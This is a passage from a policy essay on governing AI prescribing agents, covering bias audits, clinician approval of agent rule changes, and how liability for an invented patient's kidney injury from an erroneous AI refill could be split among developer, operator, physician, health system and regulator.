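An independent auditor could find some of the bias that does not show up in stored records. The auditor could give the agent 1,000 invented cases in which two drugs were equally suitable, then swap the manufacturers' names and run the cases again. If the agent chose the affiliate's drug in 640 cases, but in only 500 when the same drug carried a rival's name, the name must have influenced its choices. This test works even if nobody can inspect the language model's internal workings.

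The auditor also needs to be independent of the company. Practice Fusion had to hire its own overseer, and a firm that depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. A state could instead choose the auditor and pay it from licence fees. Even then, a yearly audit could leave a harmful change in place for months.

States could instead limit who owns an AI prescriber. Requiring physicians to own most of the company would resemble the traditional ban, but physicians can also put profit first, as Dr Bender's clinics and Brody's prescriptions show. Friendly physicians could also serve as owners in name only, and companies might struggle to raise money. A narrower rule that barred drug makers and pharmacy chains from owning AI prescribers would remove one serious conflict of interest with fewer drawbacks. Drug makers and pharmacy chains could still pay for influence, though, and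 the company that owned the AI prescriber would still profit from unnecessary renewals.

Another option is to put the system's clinical rules under *separate clinical control*. The company would build and run the software, but a group of licensed clinicians would have to approve the drug list, the referral rules, the agent's instructions and any change of language model. California already requires something similar of its health plans. They may employ doctors, but they must keep medical services separate from financial and administrative management, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

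Requiring clinicians to approve changes to the agent comes closest to what the ban does for doctors, because someone with a professional duty to patients could again refuse the owner. It is also practical, because reviewing changes takes much less time than approving every renewal. If five clinicians each spent two hours on each of 50 changes a year, the work would take 500 hours. Approving 10,000 renewals a day at one minute each would take about 500 hours every three days. If the company wanted to cut referrals from 28% to 20%, the clinicians could ask which patients the agent would stop referring and test the change on past cases first.

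The Cicero act creates a limited version of such a role. Every service that prescribes must appoint a medical director, a licensed physician who oversees its scope, safety protocols and quality. But the company chooses the director, and the act gives the director no veto over changes and no protection from dismissal. It also states that holding the post is not in itself practising medicine in individual cases. The company could therefore argue that the remaining ban on controlling clinicians' judgement does not cover the director's decisions about the software.

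California's enforcement cases suggest how to make the role more independent. The state's settlement with Aspen Dental, a dental management company, stopped it from evaluating clinical staff, setting clinicians' pay and charging fees based on revenue. An AI company's clinicians could similarly serve fixed terms for a flat fee, and the company could be required to get the state's consent before removing one early. The clinicians would still depend on the company for much of their information and could not inspect another firm's language model, so they would need the independent auditor's test results.

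Cicero's supporters could object that doctors would use a veto to protect their own jobs. The clinicians should therefore have to give a written medical reason for each refusal, and the company should be able to appeal to the licensing director. During the appeal, the agent would keep running under the old rules, unless the clinicians or the director thought those rules were dangerous.

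## Who should bear the sanctions and the liability

Clinicians who control an agent's rules can prevent some errors, but others will reach patients. If one injures a patient, someone has to compensate them, and the state may also want to impose a sanction, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. In Dr Hale's practice, the patient would sue her and the board would discipline her. An AI service divides her work among several companies and people, so whoever should compensate the patient may not be the one who should lose a licence.

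### One injury and six candidates

Ray Ortiz is an invented patient, a 58-year-old roofer who takes lisinopril. His health system offers refills on its website through an AI agent. A separate company, the operator, runs the agent on a language model that it rents from a developer. In January a hospital laboratory finds that Ortiz's kidneys are failing, and the hospital sends him a letter that he never opens. In March he asks for a refill. The agent searches nine years of test results, mistakes a normal one from 2019 for the latest, and renews the drug for 90 days under Dr Hale's name without a doctor's approval.

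By May, Ortiz needs dialysis. His medical costs and lost earnings come to $1.5 million, and a jury would value his pain and suffering at another $1 million.

The developer had warned its customers that the model sometimes confuses dates in long documents. The operator read the warning but postponed a simple date check to launch on time. Dr Hale receives a flat monthly fee for acting as the named prescriber. She adopted the refill protocol but could not change the software. The state let the agent work without prior review after 250 clean cases.

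| Candidate | How it could have prevented the injury | What it knew | What it gained | Whether it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | By improving the model | The general fault, but nothing about Ortiz | A few cents | Probably, if it is a large company |
| Operator | By adding the date check | The warning and his full record | Most of the $4 fee | Up to its insurance and the $2 million it has in the bank |
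| Named physician | By refusing to lend her name | Nothing about his case | Her monthly fee | Only if her malpractice policy covers AI |
| Health system | By blocking refills after the January test | The test result | Its doctors' time | Probably |
| Regulator | By testing the agent on long records | Monthly summaries | No money | Yes, but states are usually immune from such lawsuits |
| Patient | By opening the letter | How he felt, but not his test result | A cheap refill | No |

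The operator has the weakest excuse, because it knew about the fault and could have fixed it cheaply. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act for people online, would place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk, which supports holding the operator responsible.

That principle does not excuse the others. The health system could have stopped the refill without understanding AI, and only the developer could have repaired the model for every service that uses it. But Ortiz should not have to work out each company's share before anyone pays him. Under *joint and several liability*, an injured person can collect the whole award from one defendant, which then has to recover the other defendants' shares. Many states have limited this rule, but they could restore it for AI prescribing and make the operator pay first.

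The companies could not escape liability by blaming the AI agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent cannot owe a duty, so someone else has to bear it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites that case and Mobley v. Workday, in which a Californian court allowed a claim that a company selling AI recruitment software had acted as the employer's agent. Neither case involved medicine, but they suggest that Ortiz could sue both the business that used the AI and the one that supplied it.

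To win, he would need to show which kidney result the agent relied on, and only the companies have that record. *Acting with AI* (2026) would require whichever developer or operator controls the logs to preserve them in a form that reveals tampering. A state could also require courts to presume that a missing log would have supported the patient.

The same paper treats users as relaxing their own control when they have a meaningful chance to review an agent's actions but knowingly let it act alone. Ortiz made no such choice, because he clicked to accept an AI refill but had no way to check which test the agent had read. If he had lied about his symptoms, a court could fairly reduce his award.

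He also had a financial reason to use the AI. A video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors costs $39, according to the contract published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, so a $4 renewal saves $35. Saving $35 is a poor reason to make a patient bear a loss of $2.5 million.

Doctronic has agreed to hold Utah's AI office and DOPL harmless from claims that arise from its work under the contract. That protects taxpayers, but it also means that regulators carry little financial risk if they approve a system too early. Perrone reports that five AI specialists oversee the refill programme and that none is a doctor. Their office must report to the legislature every year on its agreements and findings, so lawmakers can at least question its decisions.

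### What prescribers think

Many clinicians expect to be blamed for an AI's mistakes. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers, of whom three-quarters were physicians and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. Since 86% already used AI at work, unfamiliarity probably does not explain their answers.

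Few respondents wanted an AI agent to prescribe without a clinician's approval. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them. For refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, support was 5% or less and opposition was above 83%.

About two-thirds said they would permit AI prescribing only if the agent stopped and passed a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. Only 5.3% thought the AI company should choose that level. This safeguard is useful when the agent's confidence is low, but it would not have helped Ortiz if the agent's confidence that it had the right test was high.

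LaRocco and colleagues then described four cases in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. For each case, the prescribers rated, from 0 to 5, the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient.

| What the agent did | How confident it was | How prescribers assigned responsibility |
|---|---|---|
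| Prescribed without telling the clinician | Low | More to organisations than to individuals |
| Prescribed without telling the clinician | High | More to organisations; the AI company's score was 0.29 points higher than when confidence was low |
| Showed the case to the clinician, who agreed | Low | More to organisations, but by a smaller margin |
| Showed the case to the clinician, who agreed | High | More to organisations; the clinician's score was 0.16 points lower than when confidence was low |

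LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the system shows them an uncertain case and they can judge it for themselves. That is plausible, but the difference was only 0.16 points, which is very small on this scale, and it comes from an exploratory comparison. The prescribers were also rating the general responsibility of an imaginary "overseeing clinician", not their own legal liability. The abstract's claim that they were "only willing to accept liability" under such conditions is therefore too strong.

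The comparison between organisations and individuals also has a weakness, because it averages the clinician's score with the patient's, which was the lowest in every case. This makes individuals as a group look less responsible than the clinician alone. A caption in the paper lists an exception for cases that the agent passed to a clinician, so the clinician may have scored higher than some of the organisations in those cases. The patients' low scores are also little evidence about consent. According to the paper, the prescribers knew that the patient had agreed to use the AI, but the printed questions do not mention this agreement.

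Many of the 67 people who added comments worried that clinicians would be liable by default. One wrote that if providers take on liability, "they should be compensated". LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong negative views may have been more likely to respond.

This survey helps show whether clinicians would agree to work with an AI prescriber, but not which liability rule protects patients, and prescribers have an obvious interest in the answer. A state could learn more from actual injuries and claims. Doctronic's contract requires a report on any harm to users and any lawsuits within 30 days of the agreement's end, which could provide some of the first such data.

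### Three liability rules

According to Bressman and his co-authors' table in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable when the AI has a restricted licence or performs a higher-risk function. The developer becomes liable as the AI acts more independently, for example in lower-risk functions.

This scale sensibly moves liability away from clinicians who no longer make the decision. But it has no separate place for an operator. Ortiz's refill was autonomous, so the developer would be liable even though the operator had skipped the date check. The scale could also tempt a developer to keep a doctor in the process mainly to carry the liability, making her the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

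In Utah, Ortiz could sue both the operator and Dr Hale. The state has promised not to discipline physicians who only lend their names, but that promise does not stop patients from suing them. Dr Hale could therefore be sued over a case she never saw, and if her insurer paid, she could have a permanent entry in the Data Bank.

Utah also lets a company *self-insure*, meaning it pays claims from its own funds. With $2 million in the bank, the operator could not pay Ortiz's full loss, and a second injured patient might get nothing. Courts have not settled who is liable when AI is used in decisions about care. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the malpractice cover in Utah's pilot may influence how they decide.

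Under the Cicero act, Ortiz would sue the operating company. The company needs malpractice insurance in line with what human specialists carry, and the act gives $1 million per injury and $3 million in total as an example. It also needs a bond of at least $50,000 for claims and failures that the insurance does not cover.

In return, the act caps *non-economic damages*, which compensate for pain, suffering and similar losses. It leaves the amount blank for each state to fill in. The cap protects companies in the sandbox that substantially comply with the act. It does not apply to gross negligence, reckless disregard or wilful misconduct, and it does not limit compensation for medical costs or lost earnings. The Cicero Institute says the cap should encourage companies to enter the market.

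If a state chose $250,000, Ortiz could recover $1.75 million of his $2.5 million loss. The insurer would pay $1 million and the bond might pay $50,000, leaving $700,000 for the operator, which could afford that once. But if 1% of the 3,650 dangerous renewals in the earlier example caused an injury like his, about 36 patients a year would have claims worth $63 million in total, and the insurance would pay only $3 million. Under the act, companies are to take the number of patients into account, so the licensing director could demand much more cover than in the example. A state that adopts the act should make that power explicit.

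The cap also leaves people who earn little with a smaller share of their losses. A retired woman with the same injury might have $300,000 in medical costs, no lost earnings and $1 million in pain and suffering. She would recover $550,000, or 42% of her loss, while Ortiz would recover 70%. Both might escape the cap by proving that the operator was reckless when it ignored the developer's warning, but the lawsuit would be longer and more expensive.

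The three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who pays for an autonomous error | Protection if the company has no money | Which individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | The developer | Not specified | None at high autonomy |
| Utah's pilots | The company, and possibly the named physician | Insurance, unless the company self-insures | The named physician, mostly through lawsuits |
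| Cicero act | The operating company | Insurance and a bond | None automatically |

Under the Cicero act, serving as medical director does not by itself make a physician liable for what the AI does. This is fair to a director who cannot veto changes, but it leaves no individual accountable for a decision like the postponed date check.

More insurance would help patients only if insurers were willing to sell it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers need a way to estimate the expected loss from an agent's observed behaviour, its setting and its customers' exposure. It compares this problem to cyber insurance, where past incidents are scarce and one event can hit many customers at once. An AI prescriber poses the same problem, because all 36 claims could come from one fault in how it reads dates. An insurer with access to the logs could test for such faults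 and refuse cover until the operator added the date check, which would protect patients before any court became involved.

### Naming a person inside the company

Finance offers a way to hold individuals responsible for software. Since January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, has required some people who work on trading algorithms to pass an examination and register as securities traders. FINRA's *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons* explains that the rule covers anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that generates orders, and anyone who supervises that work from day to day.

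FINRA exempts junior programmers from registration, but it wants each firm to identify at least one person who understands both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the product will comply with the rules. The firm remains responsible for everything the algorithm does, even if another company built it. If a firm buys a finished algorithm, nobody there has to register as its designer, but the person who monitors its performance must register.

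A similar rule for AI prescribers would have covered the operator's manager who postponed the date check, but not the engineers who built the language model, because they work for another company. A state would also need a broader definition of a significant change than FINRA's, which generally excludes a switch to a different data supplier. For a refill agent, losing access to laboratory results could be more dangerous than most changes to its code.

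The notice on the proposal from the SEC, the federal securities regulator, gave the significant role of such algorithms in the markets as the reason for the rule. FINRA believed that registration could help to reduce or prevent problematic conduct, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *New FINRA registration requirement for algo traders*. FINRA made this prediction before the rule took effect, so it does not show that registration works.

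Britain's Senior Managers Regime places responsibility higher up the hierarchy. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators approve the people in the most senior posts, and each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

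In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, fined the former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly. TSB had already agreed to pay £48.65 million. An operator that relies on another company's language model is in a similar position, because it has to check a product it did not build.

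The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, and most of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have a reason to give their regulator a positive answer, and the survey did not measure whether customers suffered less harm.

English law firms provide a closer comparison, because solicitors, like doctors, hold a personal licence. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licenses solicitors and their firms in England and Wales. *Authorising the Algorithm* (San Miguel, 2025) reports that the SRA announced on 6 May 2025 that it had approved Garfield.Law. Garfield's AI helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

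Named solicitors are responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry a minimum level of insurance. The AI takes no step without the client's approval, and it cannot propose case law, because language models often invent it. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that one of the system's two creators is an experienced commercial litigator. He is much better placed to answer for the system than a physician who takes nominal responsibility for software she cannot change.

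Garfield is weaker evidence for autonomous prescribing than it may appear. A business owner can check the amount in a letter about an unpaid invoice, but Ortiz could not judge his own refill. A wrong letter is also easier to correct than kidney failure. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which analyses people's eligibility for visas and citizenship. Mistakes about immigration can be much more serious than mistakes about invoices, so LawFairy's record may be more informative. The SRA has described the checks it made before approving Garfield and has promised to monitor the firm closely, but that promise is not evidence of how the firm has performed.

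Britain's Automated Vehicles Act creates an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how a driverless car drives itself. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that other policymakers define such roles clearly, since a fully automated system has no human operator to hold accountable. States could likewise require the operator, the developer and the health system to agree, before launching a prescribing AI, which of them will compensate an injured patient first.

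### Objections and replies

Developers can object that they sell the same model to thousands of businesses and cannot foresee every use. If they had to pay for every medical error, they might forbid medical use. A state could limit their liability to faults they knew about or should have found, in uses they had agreed to support. In Ortiz's case, the developer's share should be small because it had given a clear warning, though it would be larger if the developer had hidden the fault.

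Making the operator pay first has a practical weakness, because the operator may be the company with the least money. That is a good reason to require insurance that grows with the number of patients, and to make the health system pay whatever the operator cannot. The health system chose the operator and could have checked its finances. A service that patients use directly has no health system behind it, so its operator should have to carry more insurance from the start.

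Hospitals would reply that such a duty could stop them from offering AI refills, especially in rural areas where money is short. They could reduce the risk by sharing one insurance policy or by choosing operators that a state had already examined. But whether a person or an AI sends the prescription, hospitals should still be fully liable for their own mistakes, such as letting a refill go through when they know the patient's kidneys are failing.

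Dr Hale should answer for the cases she reviews, if she has enough time and information, and for any rule she has the power to change. If she neither reviews the case nor has power over the rules, her name should not be on the prescription. Public Citizen and the medical associations could argue that if physicians stop being liable, nobody will owe the patient a professional duty. But Dr Hale's liability did not protect Ortiz, because she never saw his record.

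There is a convincing argument against letting patients sue regulators for approving a system that later causes harm. Officials might approve nothing, and people without a doctor would lose a useful service. States can instead publish the evidence behind each approval and give an independent body the power to reopen the decision. Utah's medical board, which can now only advise, could do that job.

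Companies might also say that patients who accept a cheaper service should accept more of the risk. This would be reasonable if patients could compare how safe the services are, but no refill company publishes its rate of serious errors in a form Ortiz could have used. Under a damages cap, he has to accept a risk that even the insurer may be unable to price.

A named manager could become a scapegoat as easily as a named physician. The company might choose someone junior, or pay the person so much to take the risk that the threat of sanctions has little effect. States could require the named person to control the launch date and the safety budget, and to sign each decision to release a new version. The manager who postponed the date check would then have known, before Ortiz asked for his refill, that a regulator could ban him from running such a service again.
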